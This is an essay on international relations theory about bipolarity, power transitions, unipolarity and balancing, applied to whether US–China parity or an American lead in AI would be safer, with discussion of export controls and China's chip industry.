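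In 1986 the historian John Lewis Gaddis called the period since 1945 the "long peace". He attributed it partly to bipolarity, but also to nuclear weapons, the spy satellites that let each superpower see what the other was building, the small amount of trade between them, and unwritten rules such as respecting each other's sphere of influence. Mearsheimer gave three reasons for the absence of war in Europe: there were two poles, they were roughly equal in military strength, and both had large nuclear arsenals.

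Nuclear weapons make it very hard to tell how much of the Cold War peace was due to bipolarity. The United States had the bomb before the Cold War began and the Soviet Union had it from 1949, so no part of the period shows how two superpowers would have behaved without it. Scholars saw the problem early. *Nuclear Technology, Multipolarity, and International Stability* (1966) points out that traditional theory favoured several powers, while arms control theorists thought a nuclear balance between two was safer than one among several. In 1964 Waltz gave most of the credit to bipolarity, but by the early 1990s he attributed the peace to both bipolarity and nuclear weapons.

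One way to separate the effect of nuclear weapons from that of bipolarity is to look at nuclear-armed rivals that were not the two poles of a bipolar system. China and the Soviet Union fought over an island in the Ussuri River in 1969 and then stopped. India and Pakistan fought in the mountains near Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, and kept the war limited. The United States and Russia have not fought each other directly since 1991, although their system no longer has two equal poles. These cases suggest that nuclear weapons do much to limit war even without bipolarity. But the cases are few, and the fighting in 1969 and 1999 shows that the weapons do not prevent every clash.

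In his 1990 article, Mearsheimer also forecast that if the superpowers left Europe, the following decades would be less violent than the first 45 years of the century but substantially more prone to violence than the 45 years after 1945. The wars in Yugoslavia and Ukraine fit the second half of that forecast. But American troops never left Europe, so his scenario did not fully come about, and those wars have not pitted the great powers' own armies against each other.

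### Earlier pairs of great powers

The other way to separate the two causes is to look at bipolar systems without nuclear weapons. Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, did this in a 1996 article and at greater length in *The Origins of Major War* (*Cornell Studies in Security Affairs*, 2000). In the book, he objects that neorealists based their case on the Cold War alone. In the three main bipolar systems before it, Sparta and Athens, Rome and Carthage, and France and the Habsburgs, the two powers were essentially equal when major war broke out.

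The origins of two ancient wars weaken the claim that allies matter less when there are only two great powers. The war between Sparta and Athens in 431 BC grew partly out of a quarrel between Corinth, an ally of Sparta, and Corcyra, which had one of the largest navies in Greece. Athens sided with Corcyra because it could not risk letting Corinth take that fleet, and Corinth then pressed Sparta to act. In 264 BC, Rome and Carthage went to war after mercenaries holding the Sicilian town of Messana appealed to both for help. In both cases a dispute on the edge of the system pulled in the two leading powers, which Waltz thought was mainly a danger of multipolarity.

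Copeland objects that polarity doesn't change from year to year, so it cannot explain why a system with two great powers is peaceful in one decade and at war in the next. He looks instead at whether a leading state expects to decline. In a multipolar system, he argues, a declining state needs a big military advantage before it dares to attack, because it may have to fight several other states. In a bipolar system it has only one serious opponent, so it may attack when the two are equal, and sometimes even when it is weaker. A great power that falls behind its only rival also has no other great power to ally with. He thinks major war becomes more likely when the decline looks both deep and inevitable, and he finds that the side that foresaw decline started the dangerous crises of the early Cold War.

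Copeland's three older cases are less clearly bipolar than they look. The Ottoman Empire was at least as strong as France in the sixteenth century and allied with it against the Habsburgs in 1536, so that system arguably had three great powers. Persia was richer than any Greek city and later paid for the fleet with which Sparta defeated Athens. The Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* (2023), a paper on multipolarity and American policy, offers Britain and France in the eighteenth century as another bipolar pair. They fought each other repeatedly, which would strengthen Copeland's case, but Austria, Prussia and Russia were also great powers then. The paper also notes that surprisingly few systems in history were not multipolar. Pairs of rivals tend to be famous because they fought, so a list of famous pairs will make bipolarity look more prone to war than it was.

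Even so, Copeland's cases weaken the strong version of Waltz's claim, because they show that two great powers can be equal, attentive to each other and nearly self-sufficient, and still go to war. They also make it harder to believe that the United States and the Soviet Union avoided war mainly because there were only two superpowers. They do not show that bipolar systems are worse than multipolar ones, since there were plenty of multipolar wars in the same centuries.

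### Would AI parity meet Waltz's conditions?

In Amodei's bipolar world, China gets millions of chips, and the United States and China have equally good AI. Waltz's argument would apply to that world only if the two countries were also the leading powers overall, and if each could see what the other has and respond in time, mostly with its own resources.

It is difficult to judge a rival's strength. In the late 1950s, American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years, and Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap". In September 1961, using satellite photographs, American intelligence cut its estimate of the number deployed to between 10 and 25. After that, the superpowers could count each other's launchers well enough to sign treaties limiting them. Satellites can also find large data centres, and a data centre's power supply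 gives a rough idea of how much computing it can do. But two developers with the same chips can produce very different models. A government can keep its best model secret, and satellites can't spot copies of it, which are just files. DeepSeek's R1 surprised investors even though the company had published its research.

When rivals can't see each other's capabilities clearly, both of Waltz's errors become more likely. One side may underestimate the other and provoke it, or overestimate it and race to close a gap that does not exist, as the Americans did over missiles. Waltz could call overreaction the lesser evil because unneeded missiles mostly cost money. Overreacting in AI could mean releasing a system before anybody has tested it properly, which is what Amodei fears from a close race. If he is right, overreaction is one of the worst mistakes a two-power world could make.

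The United States did not use its four-year monopoly on the atomic bomb to force a settlement on the Soviet Union, but AI may give a rival much less time to catch up. If costs keep falling at the rate Amodei estimated, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $25 million next year. A follower can therefore reach last year's frontier cheaply, and distillation makes it cheaper still, which helps restore the balance. Reaching this year's frontier is much harder, particularly if the leader's AI is speeding up its own research. Parity then lasts only if last year's model is good enough for deterrence, and there is little evidence on that yet.

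The requirement of self-sufficiency fits AI worst. Waltz thought the most dependable way for a state to balance a rival was to build up its own power, but American export controls are meant to stop China from doing this in AI, despite its large industrial base. The United States relies on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines. It could turn against Britain and France over Suez because it did not need them, but it could not treat Taiwan that way without risking its lead in AI. In this respect its position is closer to Germany's in 1914, when losing one weaker partner would have changed the whole balance. China also claims Taiwan, so the United States depends on the place where the two powers are most likely to fight.

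Amodei expects parity to give way to a Chinese lead. If he is right, Waltz's argument is of little help, because it describes two powers that stay roughly balanced, and Copeland's is more relevant. Copeland expects the first dangerous move to come from the state that foresees its own decline. That would be the United States if American leaders shared Amodei's forecast, and China if export controls succeeded.

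Nuclear weapons are the main reason to think a bipolar AI world would do better than Sparta and Athens. The United States and China both have them, and each would risk enormous losses in a major war, whichever had the better AI. But nuclear weapons would also deter war in a unipolar AI world, as long as the leader's AI could not find or disable the other side's weapons. The best argument a follower of Waltz could make for parity is that two equal AI powers might each prevent the other from gaining that ability. This argument works only if both sides' systems improve at about the same pace.

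## Why do other scholars expect peace from one dominant power?

Waltz and Mearsheimer thought two great powers were safest when they were about equally strong. Other scholars think great powers are most likely to fight when they are about equal, and least likely to when one is so far ahead that no other could hope to replace it. If these scholars are right, Amodei has more support from theory than he claims. But they attach conditions to this peace, and a lead in AI alone does not obviously meet them.

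### When a challenger draws level

The American political scientist A. F. K. Organski proposed power transition theory in his 1958 textbook *World Politics*. He described the world as a pyramid, with one dominant state at the top, several great powers below it and many weaker states at the bottom. The dominant state and its friends are content with the rules of trade and diplomacy because they wrote most of them. A great power that industrialised later had little say in the rules and may resent them. A large country can catch up with the leader by industrialising, without conquering anybody. Organski thought war was most likely when a dissatisfied latecomer came close to the leader's strength, because a much weaker state would expect to lose and a satisfied one would have little to fight for. The United States overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century but accepted most of the British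 order, and the two countries stayed at peace. Germany drew level with Britain shortly before 1914, wanted a larger place in the world, and went to war with it.

Robert Gilpin, a political scientist at Princeton, explained in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) why dominant states lose their lead. The winner of a great war sets up an order that suits it, and for a while it earns more from that order than it spends on defending it. Then its costs rise, because it takes on more commitments abroad while its citizens consume more and invest less. Its technology also spreads, as when British engineers and machines helped build railways and cotton mills in countries that later competed with Britain. Eventually a rival is strong enough to contest privileges that the leader won when it was stronger. Gilpin thought states had usually settled such contests by a hegemonic war, a war over which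 state leads the system. His examples include the world wars and the wars against Napoleon. The winner then starts the cycle again. So Gilpin gives reasons to expect peace while the lead is clear, but equally good reasons to expect the lead to shrink.

Scholars in this field disagree more than their shared vocabulary suggests. In *The War/Hegemony Debate 2*, Goldstein describes two other schools, one led by George Modelski and a Marxist one led by Immanuel Wallerstein, that each explain the great wars by their own cycles.

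The best-known test of power transition theory is in *The War Ledger* (1980), by Organski and Jacek Kugler. They took the strongest powers between 1860 and 1975, measured their power by gross national product, and compared them in pairs over periods of about twenty years. They called two states equal if the weaker had at least 80 per cent of the stronger one's output. They found the following:

| The two states | No major war | Major war |
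|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 4 | 0 |
| Equal, neither overtaking the other | 6 | 0 |
| Equal, one overtaking the other | 5 | 5 |

All five wars came in the ten cases where one state was overtaking the other. If the wars had been spread at random among the twenty cases, the chance of this would be about 1.6 per cent. But Organski and Kugler counted pairs of states, and most of the five pairs fought each other in one of the two world wars, so the result depends on only a few separate events. In 1988 Henk Houweling and Jan Siccama repeated the test with a fuller list of great powers and a different measure of power, and also found that overtaking made war more likely.

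In the original table, half of the overtakings were peaceful. Power transition theorists say the peaceful challengers were satisfied, but satisfaction is hard to measure before a war. Woosang Kim compared each state's alliances with the leader's, and Douglas Lemke and Suzanne Werner looked for unusually fast arms build-ups. A state that expects a war for any reason will look for allies and buy weapons, so both measures partly reflect the approach of war rather than satisfaction.

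Richard Ned Lebow and Benjamin Valentino raised a more basic objection in *Lost in Transition* (2009). They found that power transitions are rare and mostly peaceful, and that great wars more often cause transitions than result from them. The Second World War, for example, ruined Germany and Japan, exhausted Britain, and left the United States and the Soviet Union as the two strongest states.

It is also unclear what the theory predicts about China. At market exchange rates, China's economy is less than 70 per cent of the size of the American one. That is below Organski and Kugler's threshold, so by this measure the dangerous period has not begun. But by the International Monetary Fund's price-adjusted measure, China overtook the United States in the middle of the 2010s, which would mean the two countries have already been through about a decade of the dangerous period without a war.

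### Wohlforth's case for a single pole

Organski and Gilpin mostly explained how a leader loses its place. In 1999 Wohlforth asked what happens when the leader is so far ahead that nobody can challenge it. He argued first that rivalry for first place disappears. Germany built a battle fleet before 1914 because its leaders thought the fleet could grow large enough to worry Britain, but no government in 1999 could expect to build one that would worry the United States.

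A large lead also reduces security competition among the other powers. Japan has less reason to arm against China if the United States protects it, and a lightly armed Japan gives China less to fear. A state that would lose any long contest with the leader is also better off getting along with it. Wohlforth therefore thought the main danger was that the United States might lose interest in the rest of the world and stop providing this protection.

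William Wohlforth called a system unipolar only if the other states cannot counterbalance the leader. In a chapter of Ikenberry's *America Unrivaled* (2002), he described this as a threshold. A leader that grows stronger before reaching it may frighten the others into uniting. Once the leader has passed it, resistance would do them more harm than good, and any further growth in the leader's power makes resisting even less attractive.

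Wohlforth thought the threshold was lower than most scholars supposed. States that could resist a leader are tempted to leave the task to others, worry more about their neighbours than about the world as a whole, and lose some freedom to act if they join a serious alliance. By 1811, for example, France had defeated five coalitions, and Russia, which might have resisted, was working with Napoleon against Britain, partly because the British opposed Russia's aims in the Ottoman Empire. The sixth coalition formed after the fighting in Spain and Russia had shown that France was weaker than it looked.

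Wohlforth's argument depends partly on how he defines unipolarity. If other states did manage to balance against the leader, he could reply that the system had already stopped being unipolar. So it is more useful to ask whether a particular lead is too large for other states to balance against, and for how long.

He thought the American lead was well past it. By his 2002 figures, the United States accounted for these shares of the totals for the world's seven most powerful states:

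- 43 per cent of economic production
- 40 per cent of high-technology production
- 50 per cent of research and development
- 55 per cent of defence spending
- 80 per cent of military research and development

The United States did this while spending only 3 to 4 per cent of its economy on defence. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures he used, it spent about $281 billion on its military in 2000, while the other six together spent about $214 billion, including $23 billion by China.

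Wohlforth cared about the breadth of the lead as well as its size. Earlier leaders had been great commercial and naval powers, like Britain, or great land powers, like France, but never both. When a leader is strong in only one area, its rivals can try to make other areas matter more. They can't do this against a leader that is strong in every area, and he thought this would make it easier for them to accept its position as legitimate.

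A single number for the concentration of power can hide this difference. Wohlforth used an index by Singer and Small that runs from 0, when the great powers have equal shares, to 1, when one has everything. For six powers with shares *s*, it is the square root of (Σ*s*² − 1/6) / (1 − 1/6). If one power has half the total and the other five have 10 per cent each, the index is 0.40. If two powers have 40 per cent each and the other four have 5 per cent each, it is 0.44. So a bipolar world can be more concentrated than a unipolar one, and the peacetime peak in his data came around 1948 to 1952. Wohlforth thought people underrated the American lead in the 1990s partly because they remembered two superpowers that had been far stronger than everyone else.

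Geography helps the United States too. Two oceans separate it from the other great powers, which are all in or around Eurasia and have more to fear from each other. If China arms, Japan and India will probably react before the United States is threatened. Wohlforth added that American leadership was already the status quo in 2002, so rivals would have had to overturn the existing order to challenge it, whereas Napoleon had to overturn the European order to dominate it.

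This argument explains well why nobody challenged the United States for first place in the 1990s, but it doesn't fully explain why the great powers got along. In a 2012 review of Monteiro's work for ISSF, an online forum on security studies, Wohlforth granted that the low level of conflict also had to be explained by the American decision to provide security in the main regions of the world. He also conceded that the argument covered only conflict among major powers, which leaves out the wars the United States fought against weaker states after 1991.

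Many scholars attribute the same peace to nuclear weapons, the spread of democracy and the falling rewards of conquest. Wohlforth discussed these explanations in *Unipolarity, status competition, and great power war* (2012), a chapter in a volume he edited with Ikenberry and Mastanduno. He answered that states also care about status for its own sake, and are more likely to fight over first place when it is unclear who holds it. In the same volume, Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, wrote in *Unipolarity* (2012) that scholars had "neither a powerful theory nor much evidence" about how unipolar systems work. I think Jervis was right, because there has been only one modern case, it began when nuclear arsenals already existed, and most of the other explanations fit it as well as Wohlforth's does.

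### What makes a leader acceptable

Ikenberry focused on the leader's behaviour, which Wohlforth mostly left out of his calculations. He asked why the allies of the United States had not drifted away once the Soviet Union was gone, and argued that the Americans had made their power less frightening by tying it to institutions.

In this argument, a state that has just won a great war, as the United States had in 1945, has two options. It can exploit other states while it is strong, but they would resist, and it would have few friends when it weakened. Alternatively, it can accept limits on its power in exchange for their cooperation. After 1945 the United States joined NATO, where it had to consult its allies, and helped found the International Monetary Fund and a system of trade rules. Other governments got a say in decisions, and they could lobby Congress and follow American debates in the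 newspapers. Such institutions are also hard to dismantle, because companies, armies and officials build their plans around them. Ikenberry thought that weaker states under these arrangements had less to fear from domination or abandonment, and so less reason to balance against the leading power.

Waltz, in his chapter of the book, thought the leader was fundamentally unrestrained. Ikenberry's introduction also mentions that the Bush administration could walk away from agreements such as the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and the International Criminal Court with little harm to itself. He asked whether restraint comes from the American political system, in which case it should last, or only from the policies of particular officials. The record since then favours the second answer. The institutions still existed in 2025, but they did not stop Donald Trump from raising tariffs on most American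 allies and pressing Denmark, a member of NATO, to give up Greenland.

In *Legitimacy, Hypocrisy, and the Social Structure of Unipolarity*, Finnemore (2009) argues that a leader undermines its own power when it ignores other states' opinions, which helps explain why unipoles often fail to get their way. Ruling by force takes a lot of resources, so a leader wants others to think its power is legitimate, and only they can grant that. To earn it, the leader has to share some power with them and work through institutions and laws, which other states can then use against it. When it breaks its own rules, it looks like a hypocrite. In March 2003, for example, when most Turks opposed the Iraq war, Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade through Turkish territory, although Turkey was a NATO ally and Washington had offered billions of dollars in aid.

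Hypocrisy can be useful to a leading power as long as other governments can pretend not to notice. *Hypocrisy (Is The Greatest Luxury)* (Farrell, 2013) introduces an article Farrell wrote with Finnemore about the leaks by Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden. They argued that the leaks were damaging because they documented what other governments had long suspected. American officials had spent months criticising Chinese hacking when Snowden's documents showed how much hacking their own agencies did.

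Legitimacy limits a leader less than a second superpower would. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 even though Turkey refused to let American troops open a northern front from its territory. Jervis wrote in *Unipolarity* that a unipole may try to expand further instead of looking after the system it already dominates. If so, the leader can become the dissatisfied state, which Organski's theory does not expect.

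### Does an AI lead meet the conditions?

Wohlforth's test requires a lead too large for any rival to overcome. In January 2025 the American lead in AI was nowhere near that large, but Amodei thought the closeness was temporary. DeepSeek could match some American models because training by trial and error, the method behind R1, was new and still cheap, and he expected only a few companies to keep up once it cost billions. He also expected export controls to make the gap in chips "grow greatly" with the next generation of computing clusters. That would widen the American lead, but a rival that reaches the frontier a year late can still compete. The United States would pass Wohlforth's test only if AI improved itself so fast that rivals never caught up, and Amodei presents this only as a possibility.

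The breadth of the American lead is a bigger problem. If China has the industrial and military advantages that make Amodei fear parity, an American lead in AI is the lopsided kind that Wohlforth thought rivals could work around. In 2025 Beijing restricted exports of rare earths, the metals that go into motors, missiles and the machines that make chips, which raised the value of a resource it controls. Amodei could reply that AI is unlike ships or steel because it would speed up all of science and technology and so eventually broaden the lead by itself. Gilpin's cycle would then depend on whether the benefits spread to China faster than the United States could use them.

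Wohlforth himself no longer relies on polarity to track such changes. In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers in the Twenty-first Century*, he and Brooks called it too blunt an instrument. They also argued, in the abstract of an article on the American position, that the United States would long remain the only state able to be a superpower, with China in a class by itself below it. When they defended a similar view in 2023, Joshua Shifrinson, a political scientist at the University of Maryland, replied in a piece posted by CISSM, a research centre at the university, that unipolarity was "an artifact of the past". In the fuller exchange, *The Long Unipolar Moment?* (2023), he argued that a country needs enough technology that is "good enough", and that the American technological lead might not decide a war with China, whereas Amodei's argument depends on a lead in AI being decisive.

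Geography is the condition the United States meets most easily, since China's neighbours would still worry more about China than about a country across the Pacific. But an AI system that could break into Chinese military networks would threaten Beijing as easily from California as from Japan, so distance is less reassuring when the lead is in AI than when it is in tanks.

NATO and the trade rules restrained the United States by giving its allies a formal voice, but no treaty gives Japan or Germany a say in how American companies or the Pentagon use the most capable AI models. Amodei's offer to share the benefits of AI is much weaker than the arrangements Ikenberry had in mind.

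Power transition theorists would also ask whether the challenger is satisfied with the existing order. In 2000 Ronald Tammen, Kugler and several colleagues advised the United States to spend the years before China caught up on making it content with that order. Export controls may delay parity, but they also show China that the leader will use the rules to hold it back. A large enough lead might make China's dissatisfaction harmless, but Wohlforth warned in a 2012 chapter that very dissatisfied states sometimes take on far stronger rivals. Japan attacked the United States in December 1941 with an economy about a fifth as large, four months after the Americans had cut off its oil.

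## Do other states unite against a dominant power?

Wohlforth thought other states would stop resisting a leader once its lead was large enough, but Waltz expected them to resist eventually, even if the leader behaved well. If Waltz was right, a unipolar AI world would not last, and efforts to preserve it might make it end sooner.

### What Waltz and Layne predicted

In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Waltz gave two reasons for thinking unipolarity the least durable arrangement. First, dominant powers take on too many tasks abroad and weaken themselves, as Gilpin had also argued. Second, even if a dominant power shows restraint, weaker states worry about what it will do later. Waltz wrote, "Unbalanced power, whoever wields it, is a potential danger to others." On this view, a dominant democracy cannot reassure its rivals just by being democratic. Waltz also thought that American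 policy had become capricious without the Soviet threat, citing Bosnia, where he said the United States acted only after Senator Robert Dole moved to make the war an election issue.

In *The Emerging Structure of International Politics* (1993), Waltz still described the world as bipolar, though in an altered form, because Russia could look after itself and no new great power had appeared. But he predicted that other states, alone or together, would balance American power. He thought Japan, China, and either Germany or a united Western Europe might become great powers within ten to twenty years.

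Christopher Layne, another neorealist, made a more precise prediction in "The Unipolar Illusion", also from 1993. He expected the world to be multipolar again between 2000 and 2010. He based this on two earlier dominant powers, France in 1660 and Britain in 1860, each of which faced several new great powers about fifty years later. The British case is weak evidence of balancing, because the United States and Japan did not industrialise to resist Britain, and Japan became its ally in 1902.

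In *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006), Layne conceded that the 1993 predictions had been wrong. But he thought his critics were mistaking the lack of a new balance of power for a lack of attempts to create one, and he pointed to China's rise.

China did become far stronger, and Waltz had written in 2000 that its economy could keep growing at 7 to 9 per cent a year for another decade or more. He was wrong about the other expected rivals. Germany stayed in NATO, and Japan also remained an American ally. Waltz had thought Japan was closer to great-power rank than China and would eventually build nuclear weapons, which it has not done. In December 2022 Japan did decide to raise its defence spending to 2 per cent of GDP, but mainly because it feared China, and Washington welcomed the decision.

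Waltz said his theory could predict that a new balance would form but not when, so a missed date does not refute it. He also said the theory implied only that major states had a strong tendency to balance when they had to, not that most states would balance most of the time. These qualifications make it very hard to test the theory on the United States alone, since any lack of resistance can count as a delay. Toft, in *From Unipolarity to Bipolarity*, sets out the sceptics' complaint that neorealists may have foreseen the return of great-power politics, but that their theory is too general and static to be much use.

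Earlier dominant powers are a better test. Waltz's examples of rulers who provoked resistance were Charles V, Louis XIV, Napoleon, Wilhelm II and Hitler, all of whom led land powers in Europe.

### Land powers and sea powers

In *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (2007), the American political scientists Jack Levy and William Thompson studied when Europe's great powers allied against the strongest of them, from 1495 onward. They reported that the great powers had systematically allied against land powers that came close to dominating Europe, but had not done so against leading land powers with smaller leads, or against sea powers that threatened to dominate the world's oceans and trade.

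Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, compared leading land and sea powers over five centuries. Coalitions against the leader were frequent in Europe and much rarer in the global maritime system. The larger the leading sea power's share of naval strength, the fewer and smaller the coalitions against it. Great powers also allied with the leading sea power more often than against it. This result is close to what Wohlforth would predict and the opposite of what scholars usually take Waltz to mean.

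Their explanation is that sea powers want access to markets more than other great powers' territory. A large army next door can occupy a country, whereas a navy mostly cannot. For example, in 1889 Britain adopted the rule that its navy should match the next two largest combined, but the rest of Europe did not unite against it. Waltz partly accepted the point about distance. He quoted a European diplomat who said that Europeans could agree on American leadership but not on one of their own, and he thought a distant hegemon was better than a nearby one.

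However, states may tolerate sea powers partly because they have a more frightening neighbour, as Britain's potential rivals usually did. Austria and Prussia fought beside Britain against Napoleon because his army had occupied their capitals. Without that danger at home, they might have worried more about the Royal Navy. The comparison therefore doesn't show how a great power would treat a leading sea power when it had no stronger enemy nearby.

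### Dominance outside Europe

Waltz claimed that his theory applied to all systems of independent states, so a test should not stop at modern Europe. Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, reported eight case studies covering more than two thousand years. The longer version, Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, includes two chapters that deal with the rise of Rome, so the cases come from seven settings:

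| Setting | Strongest power | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East, 900–600 BC | Assyria | dominated most of the region, then fell to Babylonians and Medes |
| Greece and Persia, 5th century BC | Persia | failed to conquer mainland Greece |
| Mediterranean, from about 200 BC | Rome | conquered the region |
| India, 600–232 BC | Magadha | conquered most of the subcontinent under the Maurya kings |
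| China, to 221 BC | Qin | conquered all its rivals |
| Americas, from 1400 | Aztecs and Incas | each dominated its own region until the Spanish came |
| East Asia, 1300–1900 | China | led the region for most of the period |

One power came to dominate in six of the seven cases. Kaufman and his co-editors also checked whether states had tried to balance, so that even a failed attempt could count in the theory's favour. Wohlforth and colleagues still concluded that the evidence contradicts any theory in which international systems tend towards balance.

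The sample is small, and it is probably tilted towards dominance because empires leave more records than failed attempts to build them. The editors also call a system hierarchical if one state dominates most of it, so Rome counts as dominant even though it never subdued Parthia, the empire to its east. Waltz could answer that Assyria did fall in the end. But by then it had been the strongest state in the Middle East for more than a century and had destroyed other kingdoms. In *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, a review of the wider debate, Nexon thought realists might be able to save a "weak" version of the theory. That seems fair, since Europe's experience also needs explaining.

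Europe was probably an exception partly because new great powers kept joining from its edges. Russia and later the United States helped to defeat states that might otherwise have dominated the continent. Kaufman and colleagues treat this as a general mechanism, in which an expanding empire meets new peoples who organise to resist it. The world no longer has such edges, so a country that wants to balance against the leading power has to rely on existing powers.

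China's later history shows how long dominance can last. The Ming dynasty conquered Vietnam in 1407, but by 1427 the Vietnamese had driven its armies out. Vietnam then resumed sending tribute to the Ming court, as Korea did, and the two did not ally against China. David Kang, who wrote the chapter on East Asia, attributes this stability to China's size, profitable trade and shared ideas about rank. Yuan-kang Wang, a political scientist at Western Michigan University, puts less weight on ideas. In his 2011 book *Harmony and War*, he found that Ming emperors attacked when they were strong and turned defensive when they were weak.

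The most serious challenges to the Ming and Qing dynasties came from elsewhere. Mongols captured a Ming emperor in 1449, and the Manchus, from the north-east, took Beijing in 1644 and ruled China as the Qing dynasty. The Qing faced no rival of comparable strength in East Asia from the 1750s until a British fleet arrived in 1840. The neighbours best placed to form a coalition mostly accepted Chinese leadership, while the challengers that ended that leadership wanted to take China's place or force it to trade.

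### Why resistance fails

Qin's conquest of China shows most of the ways balancing can fail. By the third century BC Qin was the strongest of seven large states. The others knew this and formed coalitions against it several times. One coalition beat Qin's army in 247 BC, but Qin's agents then spread rumours about the coalition's commander, and his king removed him. From 230 BC Qin conquered its six rivals in turn. Qi, the furthest from Qin, stayed out while the others fell. Its chief minister had taken Qin's money, and in 221 BC Qi surrendered almost without a fight.

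Qi was passing the buck, and the temptation to do so grows with the number of threatened states. Suppose any one of *n* states could stop the leader by giving up 4 units of payoff, and each state gains 10 units if somebody does. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. If the states are alike and cannot agree on who should act, each acts with a probability that makes the others indifferent between acting and waiting, and the chance that nobody acts is (4/10)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)). This is 16 per cent with two states and about 33 per cent with six. The problem is usually worse in practice, because one state can rarely stop the leader alone, and a state that joins a coalition may make the sacrifice and still lose.

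Some states side with the leader because they expect a reward. Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, argued that scholars had overlooked this motive by assuming that states do so only out of fear. In October 1938, for example, Poland took the district of Teschen from Czechoslovakia while Germany was dismembering the country, but Germany invaded Poland eleven months later.

A weaker state can also fail to resist because copying what made the leader strong usually hurts powerful people at home. In Chu, one of Qin's rivals, the reformer Wu Qi curbed the nobles' privileges, and they killed him in 381 BC, as soon as the king who protected him died. Nobles in Qin had the reformer Shang Yang killed in 338 BC, but the state kept his system of registering households and rewarding soldiers with land and rank.

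Finally, a leader is harder to stop if conquest makes it stronger. In 316 BC Qin seized what is now Sichuan, and grain from there helped feed its armies in later campaigns. Nationalism has made foreign rule much harder to sustain since then, as France found in Algeria, and nuclear weapons make the conquest of a great power close to suicidal. These changes reduce both the danger that a dominant state will conquer the others and their need to unite against it.

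Buck-passing matters much less in the contest over AI, because China is the only country with a realistic chance of matching the United States. Most other countries could do little to change the outcome, and Kaufman and colleagues expect such weak states to hide or join the stronger side.

### Soft balancing and China's arms

When no military alliance formed against the United States, some scholars looked for milder resistance. In 2005 Robert Pape, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, argued that states had begun "soft balancing", using diplomacy, international institutions and economic measures to make American power harder to use. He blamed the Bush administration's willingness to act alone, above all in Iraq. French leaders had said they wanted a world of several poles.

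Brooks and Wohlforth replied the same year. They examined the cases that supporters of soft balancing cited most often, including Russia's partnership with China, its help for Iran's nuclear programme, European plans for joint defence and the opposition to the Iraq war. They found simpler explanations for each. Russia's nuclear industry needed customers, for example, and European governments wanted to be able to deal with crises like Kosovo when the Americans did not want to. Other critics objected that soft balancing was a new name for ordinary diplomatic friction, and if every disagreement counts as balancing, the prediction can't be proved wrong.

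Layne identified another form of balancing, economic prebalancing, in which a state avoids an early arms race and first closes the economic and technological gap. This describes China after 1991 rather well, but China would have wanted to get rich even if the United States had been weak, so growth alone doesn't show that it was balancing.

China's armed forces are better evidence. In 1996 the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups to the waters near Taiwan during a crisis, and China afterwards invested heavily in missiles and submarines that could keep carriers away. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, China spent an estimated $314 billion on its military in 2024, more than thirteen times its 2000 figure without adjusting for inflation. But military spending hardly changed as a share of GDP, staying somewhat under 2 per cent. A government straining to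 catch up would normally spend a larger share, as the United States did after 1950. China's nuclear arsenal has grown much faster than its economy, from just over 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024 by the Pentagon's estimates. Those weapons are mainly directed at the United States, so the nuclear build-up is the clearest case of internal balancing.

China has done much less external balancing. It declared a "no limits" partnership with Russia in February 2022, and its companies have since supplied components that Russia needs for its war in Ukraine, but the two have no mutual defence treaty. Defense Priorities (2024), a think tank that favours a smaller American role abroad, argues that pursuing primacy pushes adversaries like these together and discourages allies from defending themselves. Waltz similarly argued in 2000 that NATO expansion was driving Russia towards China.

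### Does an AI lead look like a navy or an army?

To most governments, the American lead in AI resembles sea power, because American companies want customers, not territory. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates agreed with Washington to build a very large AI data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi around American technology, a fairly pure case of bandwagoning for profit. The European Union announced in February 2025 that it would try to mobilise €200 billion for AI, although European businesses still buy American models. Layne would call the EU's plan leash-slipping, because Europe wants to be able to act without the United States but isn't arming against it.

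This tolerance depends on access to trade and technology. During the American War of Independence, the British navy searched neutral ships and seized cargoes bound for its enemies. In 1780 Russia, Denmark and Sweden formed the League of Armed Neutrality to protect their trade, and by the end of that year Britain was also fighting France, Spain and the Dutch. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have capped the number of advanced AI chips that most countries could import, including NATO members such as Poland. The Trump administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply. If the United States revived a similar rule, friendly governments would have a stronger reason to look for other suppliers.

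To China, the same lead looks more like an army on its border. The export controls deny China the kind of access that led other states to tolerate sea powers. The Pacific offers little protection against AI-assisted hacking, and the United States already has troops in Japan and South Korea. China also has no neighbour that threatens it more than the United States does. In the 1970s it moved closer to the United States because it feared the Soviet Union, which had a large army on China's northern border, but Russia is now its partner.

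Levy and Thompson found that Europe's great powers tolerated land powers with modest leads but united against those that came close to hegemony, which further complicates Amodei's plan. If China reacts to AI in the same way, a lead of a few months would provoke less resistance than the commanding lead Amodei hoped for. If Wohlforth is also right that an overwhelming lead discourages resistance, the United States would have to pass through the range that alarms Beijing most before its lead was large enough to have that effect.

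### China's home-made chips

China's attempt to make its own advanced chips is the best available test of the balancing prediction for AI. Waltz thought that trying to hold on to dominance was "the surest way to undermine it", and Ding made a similar argument about export controls. But the controls of October 2022 cannot have caused China's effort to replace foreign chips, which began years earlier, although they may have strengthened it. In 2014 Beijing set up a national fund to invest in chipmaking, and the following year its industrial plan called for China to produce 70 per cent of the chips it used by 2025. Outside estimates put the share at about a quarter in 2023.

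The export controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers. Chinese AI companies had preferred Nvidia's chips, which were faster and came with software that engineers already knew. Once the controls cut off the best of them, Huawei and smaller designers no longer had to compete with those chips. In May 2024 the Chinese government put another 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) into a third round of its chip fund, roughly as much as in the first two rounds together. In December 2025 Reuters reported that the government was requiring chipmakers to use domestic machines for at least half of the equipment in new production lines.

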